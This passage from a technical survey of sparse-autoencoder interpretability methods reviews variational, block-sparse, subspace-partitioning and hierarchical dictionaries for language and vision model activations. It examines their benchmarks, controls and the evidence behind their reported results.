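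The feature counts in that version are inconsistent. It gave the dictionary size as 2,048 but plotted 6,970 living features for the ordinary SAE and 1,227 for the variational one. A mistake in the stated size would explain this. The earlier post described the dictionary as four times the width of the model's MLP. The MLP in each layer is 2,048 units wide in both models, which would make 8,192 latents. A November 2026 revision of the paper gives a size of 8,192 for the pair of dictionaries it scores on the disentanglement tests.

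The more basic problem is what the prior does. In these experiments, both the prior and the encoder's distribution had variance 1 for every latent and no correlations, so Λ and S in the KL formula from the previous section are both the identity matrix. The trace is then k and the logarithm is 0, which leaves

½ [k + ‖μ‖² − 0 − k] = ½ ‖μ‖²

This prior's penalty is half the sum of the squared activities. It has no blocks or links and treats every latent alike, so a failure of this prior is not evidence against block-diagonal or graph-Laplacian priors.

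The revised version by Baker and Li goes further. It describes the configuration they had released as one with the variance fixed at 1 and sampling switched off, so the supposedly variational model was an ordinary TopK SAE with a squared penalty. To confirm this, they trained a TopK SAE with an explicit squared penalty and compared it with their own model over 13 seeds each. The two differed at first. The gap closed after the researchers matched five details of the implementation:

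- whether the penalty starts at full strength or builds up gradually
- how the bias enters the encoder
- the initial scale of the decoder
- the way training adjusts the decoder's gradients
- the distribution of the initial weights

These details are unrelated to priors, but each had a statistically significant effect on reconstruction and on the number of nearly dead latents. The small difference in R² between the graph and L1 crosscoders could come from such a detail, if their code differed in one, or from ordinary variation between seeds.

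With sampling off, the penalty lowered the variance explained only slightly, to 88.9% from 90.0% for TopK alone. But it did not push features to become more general or to move apart. The penalty favours duplicates, because the sum of squares halves when two latents with the same direction share a component equally.

The revision also casts doubt on the 2025 post's explanation that dead features caused the weak reconstruction. Across nine variants with fixed variance, those that reconstructed activations better tended to have more features that were nearly dead. Baker and Li describe this analysis as exploratory.

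### Sampling before selection

When the model could learn its own variances, turning on sampling reduced explained variance from 90% to about 33%. Removing the KL term recovered only 2 percentage points, so sampling caused nearly all of the drop.

This happened because the noise reshuffled TopK's ranking of the latents on every pass. In a trained TopK SAE that keeps 256 latents, the last one kept and the first one dropped typically differ by only 0.0001, while the variational model's noise had a standard deviation of at least 0.05.

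Baker and Li measured this by running the same token through the same model twice and comparing the two sets of selected latents. Two random sets would have a Jaccard similarity of 0.067.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Variance explained | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| none | 90% | 1 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 0.29 |
| 0.14 | 61% | 0.17 |
| 0.22 | 47% | 0.11 |
| 0.61 | 25% | 0.08 |

At a noise level of 0.22, the encoder had set about a quarter of the selected latents to zero, and they entered the top 256 only because of the noise. BatchTopK failed in much the same way.

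JumpReLU selects latents by threshold instead of by rank, and the selected sets were much more stable, with a similarity of about 0.7 at most noise levels. But the number of active latents varied between 122 and 331, against a target of 256, and the variance explained was at most 79%, compared with 92% without noise.

These results concern one layer of a small model, but they also matter for structured priors, because replacing the isotropic prior with a block-diagonal or graph-based one would not remove the noise before the selection step. To test such a prior with TopK, a researcher could leave out the sampling and train on the penalty ½ μᵀΛμ directly. Baker and Li suggest other remedies that keep some randomness, such as putting the noise into the choice of active latents or using a prior that allows exact zeros.

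### Two unreliable measures of disentanglement

The better disentanglement scores in the first version were the main result in favour of the variational SAE. They came from two tests in SAEBench, a widely used collection of SAE tests.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as biographies in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. The researcher switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), the researcher switches off the latents that matter most to one classifier, such as one for a particular profession, and checks whether that classifier's accuracy drops more than the accuracy of classifiers for other professions.

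A dictionary with few living latents may do well on both SCR and TPP simply because selective removal is easier. In the revision, Baker and Li therefore cut the ordinary SAE down to its 1,474 most used latents, matching the number alive in the variational SAE. The variational SAE still scored higher on SCR (0.10 against 0.02), but it scored lower on TPP (0.11 against 0.19).

Neither the TPP result nor the SCR result deserves much weight. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, compared both scores with the true quality of SAEs trained on synthetic data and recommends using neither test. At the usual setting, TPP had no correlation with how well the decoder directions matched the true features, and a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the tests removed 500 latents at a time, both scores fell as training went on.

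### A variational model with a switch

Lu and colleagues obtained much better results with the same isotropic prior by changing how the decoder uses the latents, so the prior's failures elsewhere don't rule out variational methods in general.

They start from a weakness of ordinary VAEs, which tend to settle on one fixed set of active latents, whereas an SAE can use different latents for different inputs. When a VAE latent has nothing to encode, the KL term pushes its distribution towards the prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The latent is then pure noise, which would spoil the reconstruction unless the decoder gives it a weight of zero. That weight applies to every input, so the latent can't be used for any of them.

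The hybrid model, VAEase, multiplies each sampled latent by a factor that depends on its own standard deviation:

z̃ᵢ = (1 − σᵢ) zᵢ

If a latent is unused for some input, σᵢ is close to 1 and the product is close to 0. If the latent is in use, σᵢ is close to 0 and its value passes through almost unchanged. The encoder computes σᵢ separately for each input, so it can switch latents on or off for each one. VAEase also avoids the problem that Baker and Li found with TopK, because it has no ranking for the noise to disturb and the encoder can make the noise on active latents very small.

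Lu and colleagues first tested whether the models could find the dimensions of known subspaces. They placed three four-dimensional subspaces in a 40-dimensional space, with each data point lying in one of them, and counted how many latents each model used for a whole subspace, which should be four. They then trained the models on about 2 million activations from a Pythia model.

| Model | Latents used for the three subspaces | Error on Pythia | Active latents on Pythia |
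|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 | 10, 11, 8 | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| TopK SAE | 10, 10, 7 | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| VAE | 13, 13, 13 | 48.0 | 87.9 |
| VAEase | 5, 4, 4 | 39.5 | 22.5 |

The VAE used the same number of latents for every subspace, close to the three subspaces' combined 12 dimensions, as a fixed set of latents would require. TopK could activate only 4 latents per point, but it used different ones in different parts of a subspace. VAEase came close to using one compact group of latents for each subspace, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture, without any information about which latents belonged together.

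On Pythia, VAEase had both the lowest error and the fewest active latents, unlike the VAE in the June 2025 synthetic experiment, which had a lower error but denser codes. Lu and colleagues also prove that, as the decoder's assumed noise goes to zero, the best VAEase solutions reconstruct the data almost perfectly and, for each manifold, use exactly as many latents as it has dimensions. The proof requires at least as many latents as the total number of dimensions across all the manifolds, and it assumes that each data point lies on one of them. A language model's activation usually combines several concepts, so the theorem doesn't directly cover it.

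The evidence is also limited because Lu and colleagues compare errors and latent counts without checking what any latent responds to. The number of latents can be right even if the individual directions mean nothing. Lu and colleagues say that explaining language models is outside the scope of their work.

VAEase is evidence for variational training but not for correlated priors, because its prior is still isotropic and its improvement over the ordinary VAE comes from a switch for each latent. This agrees with the analysis of block sparsity, where the switch that turns a block on or off matters more than the covariance inside the block.

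### Priors that nobody has tested

Another post announced for the series, on variational SAEs with graph-based priors for categories, would have been the most direct test of the original proposal, but it seems never to have appeared. It isn't in the contents list of *From Messy Shelves to Master Librarians*, an earlier version of the post with the family-tree heatmap. The crosscoder post lists the variational SAE post as part three and itself as part four, but its text also describes it as the third post of the series.

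There appears to be no published test of a block-diagonal Gaussian covariance on a language model's activations, in this series or elsewhere. Within the series, the synthetic experiment used an isotropic prior and a full covariance matrix, the crosscoders used an isotropic prior and a graph, and the variational SAEs used only an isotropic prior.

One test of graph penalties on large models was better controlled. Yeon and colleagues compared otherwise identical systems with and without a graph and found that the graph made Llama 3 8B better at selectively refusing harmful requests. But their graph connects neurons and smooths the decoder directions, so the result does not show whether linking latents helps.

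*From Oragnized Shelves to Layered Catalogs* lists several of the missing comparisons as next steps for its crosscoder work: symmetric graphs, a combination of the graph penalty with a small L1 term, ablations, and larger models. It does not list shuffled links, which would be easy to add.

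## Dictionaries built from blocks of directions

Covariances and graph penalties keep the single latent as the basic unit and add relations between latents. Block sparsity instead makes the basic unit a block of several directions that switch on and off together. Researchers have built several architectures of this kind and tested some of them on language models.

### Three ways to select blocks

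Fel and colleagues call their architectures block-sparse featurizers, using "featurizer" for any method, including an SAE, that breaks activations into parts. All three versions rebuild an activation by summing the contributions of the active blocks, and all allow negative coordinates inside a block.

The Vanilla version is the closest to a TopK SAE:

1. A linear encoder computes b coordinates for each of the G blocks.
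2. The score of a block is the length of its vector of coordinates.
3. The k blocks with the highest scores keep their coordinates, and all other coordinates become zero.
4. The decoder multiplies each remaining coordinate by its own direction and adds up the results.

Suppose the encoder produces (3, 4), (4.5, 0) and (1, −2) for three blocks of two latents each. Their lengths are 5, 4.5 and about 2.2, so selecting blocks by length with k = 1 keeps only (3, 4). Applying TopK to individual latents with k = 2 would keep 4.5 and 4, which belong to different blocks.

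The Grassmannian version is named after the space of all subspaces of a given dimension. It selects blocks in the same way, but the directions inside a block must have length 1 and be at right angles to each other, so no two can become copies. The encoder reuses the decoder's directions, multiplied by one learned scale factor. The directions drift slowly during training, so in practice it is enough to restore the right angles every 20 steps.

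The Group Lasso version does not fix the number of active blocks. It applies the group lasso's shrinking step with a learned threshold for each block, and adds the group lasso penalty to the loss only while too many blocks are active.

### A test on sums of known shapes

To check whether the blocks find real structure, Fel and colleagues generated data from 128 known shapes in a 128-dimensional space. Half were line segments, each along a single direction, and the rest were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four shapes. The shapes need about 240 dimensions in total, so they can't all be at right angles to one another. This makes the test harder than the similar one by Bhalla and colleagues, whose space had just enough dimensions for its 48 shapes.

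For each shape, the researchers found the block whose activity best predicted the shape's presence, then measured how much of the shape's contribution that block reconstructed on its own (R²). As an upper limit, they used an "oracle" that was given the active subspaces and solved only for the coordinates.

They also tested two rival designs with multi-dimensional units. SMixAE, which Francel proposed for language models in 2026, passes the activation through many small "experts" and keeps the ones with the longest outputs. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues described the other, a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), in *From Directions to Regions* (2026).

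| Method | R² per shape | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.99 | |
| Three block-sparse featurizers | 0.93 to 0.97 | |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The TopK SAE was the Vanilla version with blocks of one, so it could also use negative activities, and the gap must have another cause. The comparison wasn't quite even, though, because the best Vanilla model used blocks of four directions, while the SAE could use only as many latents as the shape has dimensions (one to three). The accompanying post by Fel, Kowal and Byun, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, describes a looser rule that allows the SAE as many directions as the block has.

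The SAE's average of 0.53 is also surprisingly low. Half of the shapes are single directions, which an SAE should find easily. If it had recovered all of these perfectly, its average on the curved shapes would be only 0.06. So the SAE either captured almost nothing of the curved shapes or had trouble with the single directions as well.

SMixAE improved when Fel and colleagues removed its rectifier, which suppresses negative values, and selected experts separately for each data point rather than across a batch. The mixture of factor analysers (MFA) has a deeper mismatch with the data. A factor analyser describes a cloud of points by a mean and a covariance WWᵀ + Ψ, where the few columns of W are directions in which the cloud varies and the diagonal matrix Ψ gives the variance of the independent noise in each dimension. MFA covers activation space with many such clouds and assumes that each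 activation comes from exactly one of them.

This assumption fails when an activation is a sum of points from several clouds. Suppose one cloud lies along the first axis and another along the second, and the activation is (1, 1). The first cloud can reconstruct (1, 0) and the second (0, 1). If MFA assigns the two clouds equal probability, it averages their reconstructions and gets (0.5, 0.5), which is half the correct length. MFA could learn a separate cloud for every combination, but there are 10.7 million ways to choose four of 128 shapes. The fix keeps MFA's learned subspaces, selects several for each activation, and solves for all their coordinates together. Fel and colleagues call this a heuristic because it abandons MFA's assumption about the data.

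The test favours block-sparse featurizers because its data follow exactly the model they are based on. A poor score for MFA here doesn't show that it describes language models poorly. According to *Through the LENS* (2026), which extends MFA to models that process images and text, Shafran and colleagues showed that MFA's regions can locate concepts in language models and steer their output.

### Counting the bits

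On real activations there are no true shapes to compare with. Reconstruction error can't settle how large the blocks should be either, since it keeps falling as blocks grow. Fel and colleagues therefore used description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a chosen accuracy. It has four parts:

- which blocks are active
- the coordinates inside them
- the part of the activation that the blocks miss
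- the dictionary itself, spread over all the tokens that use it

Specifying which blocks are active often takes the most bits, and grouping directions into blocks greatly reduces that number. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 of 1,000 blocks, so specifying one choice takes log₂ of that number, about 78 bits. If each block has three directions, an SAE with the same directions has 3,000 latents, and specifying 30 of them takes about 239 bits. Both methods must also encode 30 coordinates, which takes 60 bits if each coordinate's variance is 16 times the tolerated squared error (½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits each). The totals are 138 bits for the blocks and 299 for the SAE. The extra 161 bits are worthwhile only if choosing latents freely improves the reconstruction enough.

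Fel and colleagues applied this measure to DINOv3, a vision model whose activations represent patches of an image. They first added rounding errors to the activations and found that image classification and segmentation barely suffered until R² fell below about 0.8. At that accuracy, the Grassmannian version needed fewer bits with multidimensional blocks than with single directions, and the fewest with blocks of two to four dimensions. The Vanilla version did best with blocks of one to three dimensions, so single directions were sometimes as good as any block. The number of bits changes little around the best sizes, and Fel and colleagues trust the general trend more than any exact size.

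These results do not directly test the saving in the example above. Along each published curve, the number of blocks and the number of active blocks stay fixed while the blocks grow, so naming the active blocks always takes the same number of bits. A dictionary with blocks of three has three times as many directions, and three times as many active coordinates, as the SAE at the start of the curve. The description length counts both, so larger blocks shorten it only if they save more bits elsewhere than they add. A better test of grouping would compare configurations with equal numbers of directions and active coordinates. For example, the sweep includes both 4,096 blocks of two with 8 blocks active and 8,192 single latents with 16 active.

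### How many dimensions a block uses

Fel and colleagues also gave blocks up to 16 dimensions and measured how many the blocks used. The average stable rank, one measure of this, levelled off at about three. Stable rank is usually defined as a block's total variance divided by the variance along its strongest direction, so it is 1 for a block that uses a single direction and 16 for a block that uses all 16 dimensions equally.

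The number of dimensions a block uses depends heavily on the measure. By effective rank, which is based on entropy, the Vanilla and Grassmannian blocks used 60% to 66% of their 16 dimensions, or about ten. Both figures could be true of the same block. For example, if the variances along its 16 directions fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, its stable rank is 3.4 and its effective rank is 10.6. With such a gradual decline, no clear cutoff separates the directions that belong to the concept from the rest, and "about three dimensions" means only that a few directions dominate.

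InceptionV1, an older vision model, has neurons that respond to curves at particular angles. One 16-dimensional block covered all of these angles. As the angle made one full turn, the block's coordinates went around a circle once and around smaller loops two and three times. These three loops accounted for 89% of the variance and lay in three different planes, so the concept takes up six dimensions. The co-occurrence theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts similar extra loops for the months, so a block for the months may need more than the two dimensions of a circle.

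All of this evidence on block size comes from vision models. Fel, Kowal and Byun find small blocks unsurprising in these models because images are projections of a three-dimensional world. That explanation gives no reason to expect small blocks in text. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity, applied directly, would be a poor match for language, much as an SAE is for curved concepts.

### Why an SAE might split a subspace

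Dalili and Mahdavi applied blocks to language models in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. The paper presents their architecture, SASA, and a theory of why ordinary SAEs divide a multi-dimensional feature among many latents.

Suppose a feature fills a region of a d-dimensional subspace and has length t, and that only k latents are available for it on each token. To keep the error below ε everywhere, the dictionary needs at least

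N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

latents for this feature, where C does not depend on ε. For a circle with one latent at a time, d = 2 and k = 1. Sixteen evenly spaced directions keep the error within 10% of the length if activities can be negative, and an error of 1% takes 158. For a feature that fills a sphere in three dimensions, ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many latents, and in six dimensions it takes 100,000 times as many. Once k reaches d, however, d latents are enough for a perfect reconstruction.

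The formula assumes that the feature fills a region of its subspace, and it can overestimate the number of latents when the feature does not. The seven days of the week, represented as separate points, need at most seven latents, whatever the dimension of their subspace. A helix occupies three dimensions but is only a curve, so the number of latents it needs grows much more slowly than the formula predicts.

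Dalili and Mahdavi tested how the budget of active latents affects splitting, using synthetic data in which each activation combined four features of known dimension. With 64 active latents, a TopK SAE used 2.0 latents for a one-dimensional feature, 8.1 for a four-dimensional one and 31.8 for a 16-dimensional one. There was no real splitting, since about two latents per dimension is expected if positive and negative values need separate latents. With 32 active latents, the 16-dimensional features were spread over 647 latents on average, and the SAE explained only 47% of their variance, while the four-dimensional features still used 8.0 latents. Splitting of this kind therefore occurs when the budget is too small for a feature's dimension. It is unclear how often this happens in a language model to a feature with as few dimensions as the circle of days of the week.

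An L1 penalty favours splitting even with no limit on the number of active latents, because one latent that points in an activation's direction has a lower penalty than two that add up to it. The researchers prove that if the feature is spread evenly over a sphere and the penalty isn't too strong, adding any direction in the subspace other than the existing ones and their opposites lowers the average loss. The proof does not cover TopK. The result agrees with Dorrell's finding that an optimal L1 dictionary with unlimited latents has a latent for every direction in which activations lie.

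### The nuclear-norm penalty

SASA selects the s groups with the longest vectors, a rule called the Top-s gate, so it works much like the Vanilla version above. The main addition is a penalty on the dimension of each group. Let E_g be group g's part of the encoder and D_g its part of the decoder. The product D_gE_g turns an activation into the group's contribution. Its singular values measure how strongly it acts along each of its principal directions, and their sum is the nuclear norm. The full objective is

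average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ‖D_gE_g‖_*, summing over the groups

The penalty acts like an L1 penalty on dimensions. It shrinks weak directions towards zero, so a group with six directions can behave like a group with two.

In a synthetic test with groups of ten, the penalty lowered the effective rank of groups that represented one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2. The effective rank of groups for eight-dimensional features hardly changed, from 8.1 to 7.9. The penalty therefore brought the groups for one-dimensional features closer to their true dimension, but they still used about four dimensions instead of one.

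Dalili and Mahdavi prove that this objective can recover a feature's subspace. Suppose the data contain a single d-dimensional feature, spread evenly over a sphere of radius t. If each group has at least d directions, one group is active at a time, and λ is between 0 and t²/d, then every optimal solution sends almost all inputs to one group, whose contribution spans exactly the feature's subspace. Two groups could reconstruct the sphere equally well by dividing it between them, but the penalty would be larger. Each part of the sphere still varies in all d directions, so both groups would need all of them and the penalty would count them twice.

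The guarantee doesn't cover activations that combine several features. With features in superposition, the encoder also has to select the right groups, which the researchers leave to future work.

### Results on GPT-2 and Mistral

Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA and three kinds of SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each dictionary had 24,576 directions and 120 active coordinates per token. SASA divided its directions into 4,096 groups of six, with 20 groups active per token.

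The absorption tests measure how much other latents replace a feature's main ones, usually for first-letter features. The researchers added a version for ten families, including weekdays, countries and colours. They also tested whether the units that detect a family reveal which member is present, such as which weekday. The table shows the best of the three SAEs on each measure.

| Measure | SASA | Best SAE |
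|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| First-letter absorption (lower is better) | 11.3% | 21.7% |
| Family absorption (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Identifying the member of a family | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Automated interpretability | 83.2% | 88.4% |

SASA had about half as much absorption, but it lost 1.3% of the model's prediction quality, compared with 0.3% for the best SAE. An SAE could also trade reconstruction quality for other gains, so it helps to compare the methods at equal reconstruction quality. A second set of runs, with 12,288 directions, allows this comparison because SASA with 240 active coordinates reconstructs about as well as the SAEs with 60.

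| Measure | SASA, 240 active | TopK, 60 | BatchTopK, 60 | Matryoshka, 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality kept | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| First-letter absorption, mean | 14.8% | 11.0% | 18.5% | 15.3% |
| First-letter absorption, full | 7.2% | 17.0% | 20.7% | 16.0% |
| Family absorption | 36.6% | 43.4% | 48.1% | 45.9% |
| Identifying the member | 68.0% | 66.1% | 56.0% | 59.9% |

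Most of SASA's advantage disappears. It is still clearly better on full absorption, which counts cases where all the main latents stay off and another latent activates instead. But TopK has less absorption on average in the first-letter test, and the difference between the two methods in family absorption is smaller than the variation between seeds.

SASA's code isn't obviously shorter in this comparison either. Choosing 40 of 2,048 groups takes about 280 bits, while choosing 60 of 12,288 latents takes about 543. But SASA's code also includes 180 more coordinates, so it is longer overall if each extra coordinate takes more than about 1.5 bits.

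The test of identifying family members also puts the SAEs at a disadvantage, because a latent qualified only if it was active on at least half of the family's examples. A latent for Monday alone would probably not qualify, although seven such latents, one for each day, would identify the weekday perfectly. SASA's score shows that one group can hold information about a whole family, but the SAEs' lower scores don't show that their codes lack this information or that it is hard to find there.

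For Mistral-7B, absorption on the first-letter test was 66.1% with a published SAE and 25.9% with SASA. The two weren't matched, since the SAE had twice as many directions as SASA and 285 active latents, compared with SASA's 80 active coordinates.

SASA also represented the months in far fewer units. The researchers selected 77 SAE latents and 8 SASA groups for their responses to month names. But each group has eight directions, so the totals are similar, at 77 and 64 directions. SASA's clearer benefit is that its strongest group for months contained a complete ring in calendar order, so a researcher wouldn't have to find and assemble the ring's parts.

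Interventions on Mistral show that such groups affect the output. When a prompt repeated a sentence and stopped just before the month's name, the model assigned 86.1% of its probability to month names. Removing the part of the activation in the month group's subspace reduced this to 40.9%, while removing a random subspace had no visible effect. Adding a vector from the group to the activations on other prompts raised the probability of a month name from 5.6% to 78.7%. Results for weekdays were similar. The experiment compared the groups only with other groups and random vectors, so it shows that their effects are specific, but not that they steer better than SAE latents.

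### Grouping or added freedom

A block can score higher than a single latent just because it has more coordinates. In one of the DINOv3 tests, Fel and colleagues looked for the block or latent that best detected each class of image. They used the class labels to fit the best direction inside each block, but a latent has only one direction, so there was nothing to fit. Larger blocks would therefore tend to score higher even if their directions were unrelated.

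The GPT-2 experiment controls for capacity better, because SASA and the SAEs had equal numbers of directions and active coordinates. If extra capacity explained SASA's lower absorption, SASA should also have reconstructed activations better, but it reconstructed them worse. SASA also allows negative coordinates, unlike most SAEs, but that should have helped reconstruction too.

The measure of family absorption still favours groups, because it scores a whole SASA group as one unit, comparing six coordinates with one. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the groups from six directions to two, family absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the 46.4% of the best SAE. First-letter absorption, which they score one coordinate at a time, rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%. Part of the improvement for families may therefore come from the size of the unit scored, but this can't explain the improvement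 for first letters.

It could have other causes, though. SASA's training normalised the activations and raised the learning rate gradually at the start, and the SAEs' training did neither. Baker and Li found that such details can significantly change an SAE's results.

Two controls would separate these explanations. The first is to train SASA with groups of one and everything else unchanged, which would isolate the effect of grouping during training. The second is to train an ordinary SAE, sort its latents into groups of six by how often they are active together, and score those groups. If the second did as well as SASA, grouping the latents after training would be enough.

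### Dividing the whole space

Block dictionaries contain thousands of blocks whose subspaces overlap. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, instead divide activation space into about a dozen perpendicular subspaces that together span the whole space.

Huang and Hahn start from groups of mutually exclusive features, such as the possible values of the previous token. Features in the same group can share a subspace with little interference, but features from different groups can occur together and should be kept apart. They confirmed this in a toy network with 12 dimensions and two groups of 20 features, where each group had at most one active feature. The network learned perpendicular subspaces for the two groups. The separation weakened when each group was inactive 75% of the time, because the groups then rarely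 interfered with each other.

Their method, neighbour distance minimisation, looks for such subspaces using only the activations:

1. Rotate the activations with a learned matrix and cut the coordinates into small subspaces of equal size.
2. In each subspace, find the nearest neighbour of every activation.
3. Adjust the rotation to make these distances shorter.
4. At intervals, estimate the mutual information between each pair of subspaces, and merge pairs for which it is too high.
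5. Stop when no pair exceeds the threshold.

To see why short distances help, suppose three mutually exclusive features lie in a plane and two others lie on the axis perpendicular to it. All activations projected onto the plane fall on three lines, so each has close neighbours. A plane that includes the axis mixes features from both groups, so the activations spread out over it and their neighbours are further away. More generally, short distances mean low entropy. A rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole space, so lowering the entropy of the individual subspaces makes them less dependent on one another. This is close to what a block-diagonal covariance assumes, but mutual information also measures dependence that covariance doesn't.

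In the toy network, the method recovered two six-dimensional subspaces almost perfectly. With up to 400 features in as many as four groups, the results were close but not exact, because the optimisation sometimes got stuck.

For GPT-2, Huang and Hahn began with 24 subspaces of 32 dimensions each and ended with 11 to 13, depending on the layer. They tested these subspaces on tasks for which earlier research had established what information the model stores and where. One task is to continue sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with those from a sentence about 1701. Replacing the contents of one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of valid answers by 29.7 percentage points, while doing the same to any of the other 12 lowered it by at most 5.4.

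They summarised such results with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 when a single subspace has the whole effect. Averaged over five tests and three ways of scaling the effect, it was 0.71 for their method, 0.56 for subspaces built from clusters of SAE features, and 0.21 for a random rotation. But they compared 24 settings of their method on these same tests, and 0.71 is the best score; the worst was 0.52. Before scaling by dimension or variance, the SAE clusters did better than their method on two of the five tests.

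The method also worked on larger models. Huang and Hahn gave Qwen2.5-1.5B prompts containing a false statement, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and had it complete the same sentence. The model repeated the false answer about 60% of the time. When they replaced the contents of one 256-dimensional subspace with those from a prompt about an invented person, the model always repeated the false answer. This subspace apparently carried the model's stored information about the person. A different 64-dimensional subspace mattered for copying from the prompt.

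Such a partition can't replace a sparse dictionary, because its subspaces have at least 32 dimensions and each holds many features that still have to be separated by other means. It would suit a prior with a dozen broad blocks, such as one for the current token and another for the topic, but not a prior with a block for the days of the week.

### What equal blocks leave out

Huang and Hahn's subspaces can grow to different sizes by merging. Fel and colleagues, like Dalili and Mahdavi, choose one size for the whole dictionary, which will be wrong for many features. In the synthetic test with 32 active coordinates, SASA with groups of eight explained 91.6% of the variance of one-dimensional features, compared with 99.6% for TopK. SASA needed about two groups for each 16-dimensional feature. Language models probably contain many one-dimensional features, so a dictionary could use blocks of several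 sizes or combine blocks with single latents.

A block with spare dimensions may also encode another feature. Both Top-s and the Vanilla rule limit the number of active blocks, so putting two features that often occur together into one block allows another block to be active. One of SASA's groups in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of the group. Dalili and Mahdavi present it as an example of how a group organises related values. It could equally be four features packed into six dimensions, a block-level version of absorption. Such mixed groups may be one reason for SASA's lower interpretability score.

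The blocks have no relation to one another. In a SASA dictionary for GPT-2, the largest cosine between directions from two groups' subspaces had a median of 0.13, about what random subspaces of four or five dimensions would give. This is reasonable for unrelated features, but some concepts need links between blocks. Beauty and softness, for example, share a general good–bad component but also have parts of their own. Because each latent belongs to only one block, the dictionary has to store the shared component twice or separate it from both. In a hierarchy, a block for dog breeds should be active only when "animal" is, but neither architecture encodes this dependence.

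## Trees and graphs built into training

Several recent SAEs link latents in a tree or graph during training, so that more specific latents depend on more general ones. Others instead link inputs that are close together in an image or text.

### A small dictionary under each latent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, attach a small SAE to every latent of an ordinary TopK SAE. Their hierarchical SAE (H-SAE) encodes an activation x in three steps:

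1. A top-level encoder selects the 32 most active latents.
2. For each selected latent j, a learned matrix Aⱼ maps x into a space of only 4 or 8 dimensions.
3. In that space, a small SAE with 16 or 64 sublatents keeps only its most active one, and a second matrix Bⱼ maps the result back.

The reconstruction is

x̂ = Σ (zⱼdⱼ + Bⱼ SAEⱼ(Aⱼx)), summing over the selected latents j

The design follows the theory of Park and colleagues, in which the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. A sublatent can be active only when its parent is, and only one sublatent per parent can be active at a time, just as dog breeds and weekdays are mutually exclusive. No Gaussian prior could favour codes with this structure. To prevent parents from only turning their sublatents on and off, the loss also includes the reconstruction error from the top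 level alone, with a weight of 0.1.

Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, collected on Wikipedia articles in many languages. The H-SAEs reconstructed activations better than TopK SAEs with the same number of top-level latents. They needed little extra computation, because only the small SAEs under active latents run.

However, the comparison gives the H-SAE an advantage. Both kinds of model select 32 latents, but the H-SAE adds a sublatent to each, so its code has up to 64 active entries. The extra entries would bring some improvement even if the sublatents were unrelated to their parents, so a standard SAE with 64 active latents would be a fairer baseline. But specifying one of 16 sublatents takes only 4 bits, compared with 14 for an additional latent in a flat dictionary of 16,384.

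The H-SAE also had less absorption on the first-letter test, and its absorption grew more slowly with dictionary size. In another test, the researchers translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token. English and French versions shared an average of 3.8 of the eight in the H-SAE and 3.1 in the standard SAE. French and Spanish versions shared 5.1 and 4.4. If the count covers only top-level latents, part of this gain may come from language-specific details moving down into the sublatents, as intended.

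The loss does not require a sublatent to be a narrower version of its parent. One top-level latent for marriage has sensible sublatents for divorce, engagement and being married. Another, for airports, has sublatents for US airports, the word "airport" and the size of airports. Only the first represents a kind of airport.

### When a child needs its parent

A common test for a parent–child pair is activation coverage, the share of the child's active tokens on which the parent is also active. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) show in *Tree SAE* that unrelated latents can pass this test. In one of their dictionaries, a latent with no discernible meaning was active on 20% of tokens and perfectly covered most of the narrower latents. Another latent, which responds to words such as "today" and "morning", perfectly covered a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it was weakly active on those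 words too.

Cao and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction condition. They train a linear classifier to detect the tokens on which the child is active, and take its weights as the true direction d* of the child's concept. The score of a pair is

min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent)

Suppose the dog latent points along (1, 0) and the labrador latent along (0, 1), while activations for labradors point halfway between them, along (0.71, 0.71). Each latent's dot product with the labrador direction is then 0.71, so the pair scores well. The time latent scores poorly as a parent of the political one because its direction contributes little to activations about political parties.

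Their Tree SAE divides the dictionary into two or four layers. Each latent has either one parent in an earlier layer or none. Training differs from that of an ordinary SAE in three ways:

- **Gating:** a child's activity becomes zero whenever its parent is inactive.
- **Cumulative reconstruction:** the first layer has to reconstruct the activation alone, then the first two layers together, and so on, with the errors added up.
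- **Reallocation:** children that have been inactive for 10 million tokens move to parents with a high accumulated loss per child. If two parents have losses of 12 and 6 and there are three children to place, the first parent gets two and the second gets one.

Gating removes the incentive for absorption between a parent latent and its own child. If the latent for "short" is a child of the one for words starting with S, switching off the parent also switches off the child, so the child can't make activations sparser by taking over the parent's role. The incentive remains for any pair of latents that the tree does not link.

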